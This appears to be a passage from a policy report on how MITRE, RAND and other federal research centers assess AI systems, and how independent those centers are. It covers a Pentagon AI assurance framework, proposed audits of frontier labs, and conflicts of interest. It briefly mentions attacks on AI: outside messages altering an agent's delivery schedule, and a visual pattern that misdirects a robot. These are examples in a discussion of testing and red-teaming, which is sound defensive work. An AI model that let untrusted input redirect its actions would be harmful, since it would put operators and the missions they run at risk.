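In April 2025, the CDAO and MITRE published a proposed framework for organizing that decision (Kapusta et al.). Its authorship shows how closely an FFRDC operator can work with its sponsor. The first author is from MITRE. Of the other six, five worked at the CDAO, including the paper's contact, and one worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which is not an FFRDC. The framework is a joint proposal and is not binding Pentagon policy.

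The framework's top-level claim is that a system, used within its defined scope, will work as intended without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims and write an "assurance case" for each, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. For the logistics agent that reads suppliers' messages, one claim might be that no outside message can change a delivery schedule without an officer's approval. The evidence could include the results of a red-team exercise.

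The process has three phases, and developers can go back to an earlier one when they find a problem.

**Prepare for assurance.** This phase has eight steps:

1. Open an assurance plan with initial objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the mission need and the conditions in which the system will work.
3. Document the system, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the people it affects.
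4. Identify the AI components, their data, the policies that apply to them and how they interact with people.
5. Define the claims.
6. Decide what evidence each claim needs, and how stakeholders will review and accept it.
7. Complete the plan by assigning roles, schedules and resources.
8. Write the procedures for monitoring and maintaining the system after it enters service.

**Establish assurance.** Developers repeat these seven steps, starting with exploratory tests and moving toward realistic ones:

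1. Plan an assessment, which may be a test, a simulation, an audit or a survey.
2. Carry it out.
3. Analyze the results for problems and gaps.
4. Choose and make improvements.
5. Check that the improvements are in place and that they solve the problem.
6. Have the appropriate stakeholders review the assurance case.
7. Get their acceptance. If they do not accept the top-level case, the work continues.

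The third phase, **maintain assurance**, lasts as long as the system is in use, and its activities have no fixed order. Staff watch for failures and for drift, which is a change in conditions or data from those the system was built for. They gather and review reports from operators, control changes and software versions, and keep stakeholders informed. They also reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes, deal with new risks and incidents, and update the plan. For example, if the logistics command replaced the agent's underlying model, the earlier red-team results might no longer support the claim about outside messages.

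The framework's main advantage is that it combines separate reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both could approve a robot that an attacker can send off course with a specially designed visual pattern. A single argument about the whole system gives reviewers a better chance of noticing this vulnerability. Developers could also save time by using the same test as evidence for several offices.

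The framework also leaves many decisions to developers. It sets no minimum performance or maximum risk, and it does not prescribe test methods or assign duties to particular offices. Developers establish the procedures by which others accept their work, so a developer could write claims that are easy to satisfy, and probably only a capable and independent reviewer would object. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the process, and they suggest templates, examples and a database of common AI hazards. The paper reports no trial, so it is still unknown whether the framework speeds up approval or catches more faults.

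### Could an FFRDC audit an AI company?

Frontier AI companies will soon need outside reviewers too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' own work has no deadline. Michael is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the dates.

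An FFRDC probably could not take one of these jobs, but that is an inference from the rules, since no public ruling settles the question. The bar on competing with firms for federal contracts does not decide it, because an audit that OpenAI pays for is not a federal contract. A stronger obstacle is the rule against FFRDCs doing outside work that the private sector offers, because private firms do offer such audits. Desai (2026), who heads a company that sells accredited AI assurance services, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord in the commentary *Schellman CEO*. Scale AI told FedScoop that it could build evaluations like DualChem in any field the government wanted.

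Accepting payment from developers for audits would also create a conflict of interest. The Pentagon may ask one of its centers for an opinion on a model it wants to buy. If the model's developer were also paying that center for an audit, the center would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer's competitors would also be uneasy about the center's access to their confidential data.

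MITRE or RAND might be able to take on an audit as a corporation, outside its FFRDCs, because the current rules exempt parent organizations from the bar. It would have to keep the audit separate from its government work and could not use the centers' privileged information. These limits would remove much of the reason for choosing it over a commercial auditor, and its government customers might still worry about the fee.

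Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a different role for FFRDCs, with the government as the customer. The Pentagon would designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409. Liu names MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, but not RAND. She is concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The assessors would check the work, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

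Liu argues that these centers have no stake in the outcome because AI developers do not fund them. She accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The cap on staff years makes it less certain that they could take on the work, and if an assessment had to fit into the 30-day access period, it would leave little time for original research on a model.

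The bigger difficulty is independence from the government. All four centers she names work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centers could catch technical errors, but a center might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the sponsor had classified a model wrongly. Publishing at least an unclassified summary of each assessment would help.

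Another proposal would place an FFRDC in the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such a laboratory would give the department its own science and engineering base for AI, including expertise for export controls and trade negotiations. Congress's ban on new FFRDCs would not prevent this, because it covers only the Pentagon. A new laboratory could hire specialists more freely than CAISI can and would not compete with missile defense for staff years. But the Commerce Department would sponsor it, so the laboratory might be unable to publish a model's test results if officials there did not want them published.

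## How independent are these centers, and how much do they shape AI policy?

All four organizations are largely independent of the companies that sell AI to the government, but none is independent of its government sponsor. Private donors matter mostly at RAND, where they have paid for some of the work on advanced AI. RAND also has the best-documented influence on AI policy. The evidence for MITRE's influence is weaker because it consists mainly of similarities between MITRE's proposals and later government actions.

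### Independence from vendors

The usual case for an FFRDC is that it sells no products, so vendors can safely show it things they would hide from a competitor. But Gallo describes a 2012 paper in which the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, argued that private systems engineering firms were at least as good as FFRDCs. The council said agencies had often favored FFRDCs before the 1990s to avoid conflicts of interest, but argued that a 2009 law on weapons buying had since produced a sizable number of private firms without such conflicts.

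This criticism applies most directly to MITRE, because systems engineering accounts for most of its centers' spending. It applies less to Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. The council accepted that FFRDCs have laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor for-profit contractors can match.

In 2016, the Defense Business Board found that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could offer, but that there were often still good reasons to use an FFRDC. Its examples were potential conflicts of interest, access to competitors' confidential information, and historical knowledge that companies lack. This suggests judging each job separately. An FFRDC is a good choice for comparing two rival vendors' unreleased models, but probably not for helping an agency write a routine AI training course.

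MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, has partly agreed with the contractors. When MITRE announced 442 layoffs in April 2025, he said that some of the layoffs involved consulting work that MITRE had drifted into over the years. According to Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), he said it was not MITRE's role to look like "consultants or a kind of job shop."

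Critics also want more competition for the contracts to run the centers. The Department of Energy tried this under pressure from Congress, and reported in 2009 that the new contractors had in most cases done no better than the old ones. A competition took about 18 months and cost each bidder an estimated $3 million to $5 million. But these competitions were over who should run a laboratory, so they don't show whether a private firm could do a particular task more cheaply.

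In 2019, according to Gallo, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Pentagon's five study centers, three of them run by RAND, and found that each center's safeguards against conflicts of interest met federal and Pentagon rules. The audit did not cover MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute, and good safeguards do not guarantee that every study is unbiased. The benefits of access to confidential data are hard to measure. In 2020 GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan for evaluating a pilot program that gave its centers access to contractors' sensitive data.

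Companies provided only $2.9 million of RAND's $469.7 million revenue in fiscal 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Personal ties to AI developers have drawn more criticism. In a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz pointed to Matheny's place on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He also noted that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND scientist, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, before the letter, but he was a trustee while RAND was advising the White House on AI rules that would affect Anthropic.

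Vendors could influence the other three in less obvious ways. Companies that sell AI products supply much of the new material in MITRE's ATLAS, so they may affect which attacks it covers well. The Software Engineering Institute needs vendors' cooperation to get flaws fixed, which could make it too patient with those that are slow to act. Lincoln Laboratory and the institute may also answer some research solicitations, which can put them in competition with private firms. None of this shows that their findings favor vendors.

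### Dependence on the sponsor

A sponsor controls a center's funding and renewals, so it can influence the center's advice without ordering changes. Analysts who expect the same office to fund next year's study may write that a system "would benefit from more testing" when they think it is not ready. The sponsor can also avoid bad news by not asking the question or by keeping the answer private. Outsiders usually see only the finished report, if that, so this influence is very hard to detect.

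Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are the most exposed because the Pentagon is their only sponsor. MITRE and RAND have several sponsors and could survive the loss of one, but each of their centers still answers to its own sponsor. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025, and more than half of that federal money came from the Pentagon and other national security agencies.

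Sponsors sometimes accept criticism. In its 2019 audit, GAO described a center's study of why weapons cost more than planned. The study found that the Pentagon needed to re-examine its assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and officials told the auditors that it had contributed to changes in policy and training. This is one example, and sponsors may find a study of cost overruns easier to accept than a warning against fielding an AI system that senior officials have already promised to troops.

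The government's checks on the centers have gaps. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees the department's FFRDC program, was not guaranteed access to yearly data on the centers' performance. Individual sponsors collected that data, and the office was guaranteed only the fuller reviews done at least every five years. GAO said the yearly data could help the office find duplicated work and judge whether the centers still served the department's priorities. It recommended requiring sponsors to share the data, and in May 2026 Gallo still listed this as something Congress could order.

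GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined Homeland Security, which sponsors a RAND center and a MITRE center. It found that five agencies there could be funding projects that nobody had checked for overlap with other research, though it did not say that the work was duplicated. It also criticized the department for not considering the risks of incomplete responses when it used surveys of the officials who receive the centers' work, and for not fully analyzing the written comments. The department accepted all eight of the audit's recommendations.

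Neither audit found that a center had slanted its advice. Better surveys might not reveal slanted advice either, because an official may rate a report highly for supporting a decision already made. Reviews by independent experts every seven to ten years, which the Defense Business Board proposed, would be a better check. The reviewers would need to come from outside this small group of organizations, which also do business with one another. RAND, for example, lists MITRE as a client.

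### The CVE contract

In April 2025 MITRE came within a day of losing its contract to run the CVE list of software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, pays for the program. On April 15 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the CVE board that a break in service would harm vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. CISA extended the contract that night, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*.

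Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reported that the $57.8 million contract was due to expire on April 16 and that the extension ran for 11 months. CISA denied that money was the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman called it a "contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved in time.

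The next day, a group of CVE board members launched a foundation that they hoped would take over the program, and a Luxembourg security center was developing a decentralized alternative. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiration date. The program appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). In September 2026, CISA promised to keep supporting the program. Some experts have asked whether another organization should take over CISA's role because of the agency's budget cuts, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

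MITRE announced its layoffs two weeks before the CVE scare, so the scare did not cause them. The layoffs affected just under 5 percent of its workforce, and a spokesperson blamed lost or canceled contracts, FFXnow reported. By then, the administration had announced more than $28 million in canceled MITRE contracts, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025). Even if all that money was for a single year, it would equal only about 1 percent of what MITRE's centers spend. Peters said MITRE made some of the cuts because it expected to lose work.

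These events show that MITRE can lose money and staff quickly when an administration's priorities change, but not that it changed its advice as a result. Barsoum's letter caused a public panic about a sponsor's contract with MITRE, which suggests that MITRE is willing to embarrass an agency. But MITRE stood to lose that contract, so the letter is poor evidence of how it would handle a finding that could only hurt its relationship with the sponsor.

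### RAND's donors

The main dispute over private money began in 2023. That year Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $16 million through its program on risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, the first gift, $5.5 million in April, went to a technology policy training program and a research fund. The second, $10.5 million in October, also supported RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion.

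President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 told NIST to develop safety standards and required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including safety test results. A few days before the signing, Matheny had said that RAND helped the White House with the order. In December, as Cruz recounts in his letter, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

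Critics saw a chain of influence from AI investors to the White House. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). VentureBeat pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Cruz, who opposed the order, argued that it protected established AI companies and that RAND's part in drafting it was "unsurprising" given its ties to those companies. In his letter, he also accused RAND of supporting government censorship.

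In a separate, bipartisan complaint on December 14, 2023, members of the House Science Committee, led by Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren, asked how NIST's new AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would award and oversee research money (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, 2023). News reports identified RAND as the expected recipient of a planned award. The lawmakers had reason to ask even if RAND was well qualified, because without an open process it would be hard to tell whether NIST had chosen researchers for their merit or their connections.

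RAND's general answer to concerns about funding is that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. It also says that philanthropy lets it study questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients. The second point has merit, because an agency eager to adopt AI may not want to pay for research on how people could lose control of it. Donors' money can therefore make RAND more independent of its sponsors.

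But donors have their own priorities, and they can affect the policy debate without giving instructions. As the *Examiner* notes, they often support people who already agree with them. If a donor pays ten such researchers, officials hear that view more often, even though no one has changed their mind. No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend, but it is still reasonable to worry that one foundation's money paid for a large share of the AI policy advice reaching the White House.

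Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND after the dispute. It gave $6 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Matheny assigned the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which later became part of CAST. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Including two other gifts in 2024, its published gifts since April 2023 total $32 million. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

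It is unclear exactly who funds CAST now, because RAND's list of funders, updated in October 2026, covers the whole organization and does not show how much each donor gave or which center received it. The fiscal 2025 entries include a fund that gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Contributions and foundation money made up about 19 percent of RAND's revenue, but the share at CAST could be much higher or lower. RAND could easily settle the matter by publishing the center's budget.

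Donors are much less prominent at the other three organizations. Public accounts of their AI safety work mostly describe federal sponsors and the companies that contribute to ATLAS. The three therefore avoid RAND's problem, but they also have less money for research that their sponsors do not want.

### What influence can anyone prove?

The evidence that RAND influenced the 2023 order is fairly strong because RAND acknowledged helping with it. Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress that September. This overlap would be weak evidence alone, since other people were making similar recommendations, but it is more persuasive alongside reports of written drafts. RAND's influence was partly temporary because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

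RAND also claims influence over AI companies. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), CAST's director, Sella Nevo, calls the center "pivotal" to US policy and to security at AI labs. RAND adds that many labs now use the security standard from his work on model weights. Readers can check the claim about labs against companies' published safety policies, and Google DeepMind has cited RAND's security levels in its own. The claim about US policy is much harder to check, and it comes from the center's own director.

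MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a July memo for the winner of that year's presidential election, recommended that independent parties red-team high-risk AI systems before federal agencies bought them and throughout their use. It also proposed a National AI Center of Excellence to develop red-teaming methods and standards. Within that center, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would let companies and agencies exchange information about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and later policies match some of these ideas more closely than others.

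| MITRE's proposal | Closest later policy | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent red-teaming before agencies buy high-risk AI | The Action Plan called for guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations; in 2026 six companies agreed to hire auditors | Not very. Neither requires an outside test before a purchase |
| Public reports on red-teaming and testing of government AI | CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings on frontier models | Policy has moved the other way |
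| A national center of excellence for AI security methods and standards | The Action Plan supported centers of excellence where companies and researchers could try out AI tools | Similar name, different purpose |
| An AI information-sharing center | The Action Plan called for one under Homeland Security | Very close, though not inside a national center |

The plan's text does not show whether officials took the idea of an AI information-sharing center from MITRE, from another adviser, or from the similar centers that banks, power companies and other industries had run for decades. The center is MITRE's best claim to influence because the plan used the same name for it as MITRE did. But given the existing centers, anyone who wanted one for AI would probably have chosen that name.

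Red-teaming was not a new idea either. MITRE's memo cites work on it by Microsoft and Google, as well as a 2023 executive order. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that MITRE gave the White House, an official's account of where an idea came from, or a policy that copied some unusual detail of the memo. MITRE may have had influence in private, since its staff advise agencies every day. The public evidence shows only that it supported some ideas before the administration adopted them.

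The Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory are even harder to assess. They influence policy mostly through technical advice to the Pentagon, and outsiders rarely see how officials use it.

### Does MITRE recommend its own services?

MITRE published the memo four months after opening its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which does the kind of testing the memo recommends. The memo also suggests that the AI security community might adopt common methods and standards "like MITRE's ATLAS". If the government had made independent red-teaming mandatory, agencies would have needed many more testers, and MITRE would have been an obvious choice. MITRE describes itself in the memo as free of commercial pressure, with no owners, shareholders or products, but does not mention the lab.

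This is a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a company would have. MITRE has no shareholders, ATLAS is free to use, and the cap on staff years limits how much extra work its defense center could accept. But MITRE needs contracts to pay its staff, as the 2025 layoffs showed. Its experience with testing gives it useful knowledge of what agencies need, and a rule against advice from anyone who might benefit would exclude most people who understand the subject.

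The proposal is sensible because a vendor has an obvious reason to overlook faults in its own system. But MITRE might not be independent either. Its engineers help agencies choose and design systems, so they would sometimes be testing the results of their own advice. An agency could avoid this by barring MITRE from testing any system it helped design, and by having someone else decide which testers are qualified.
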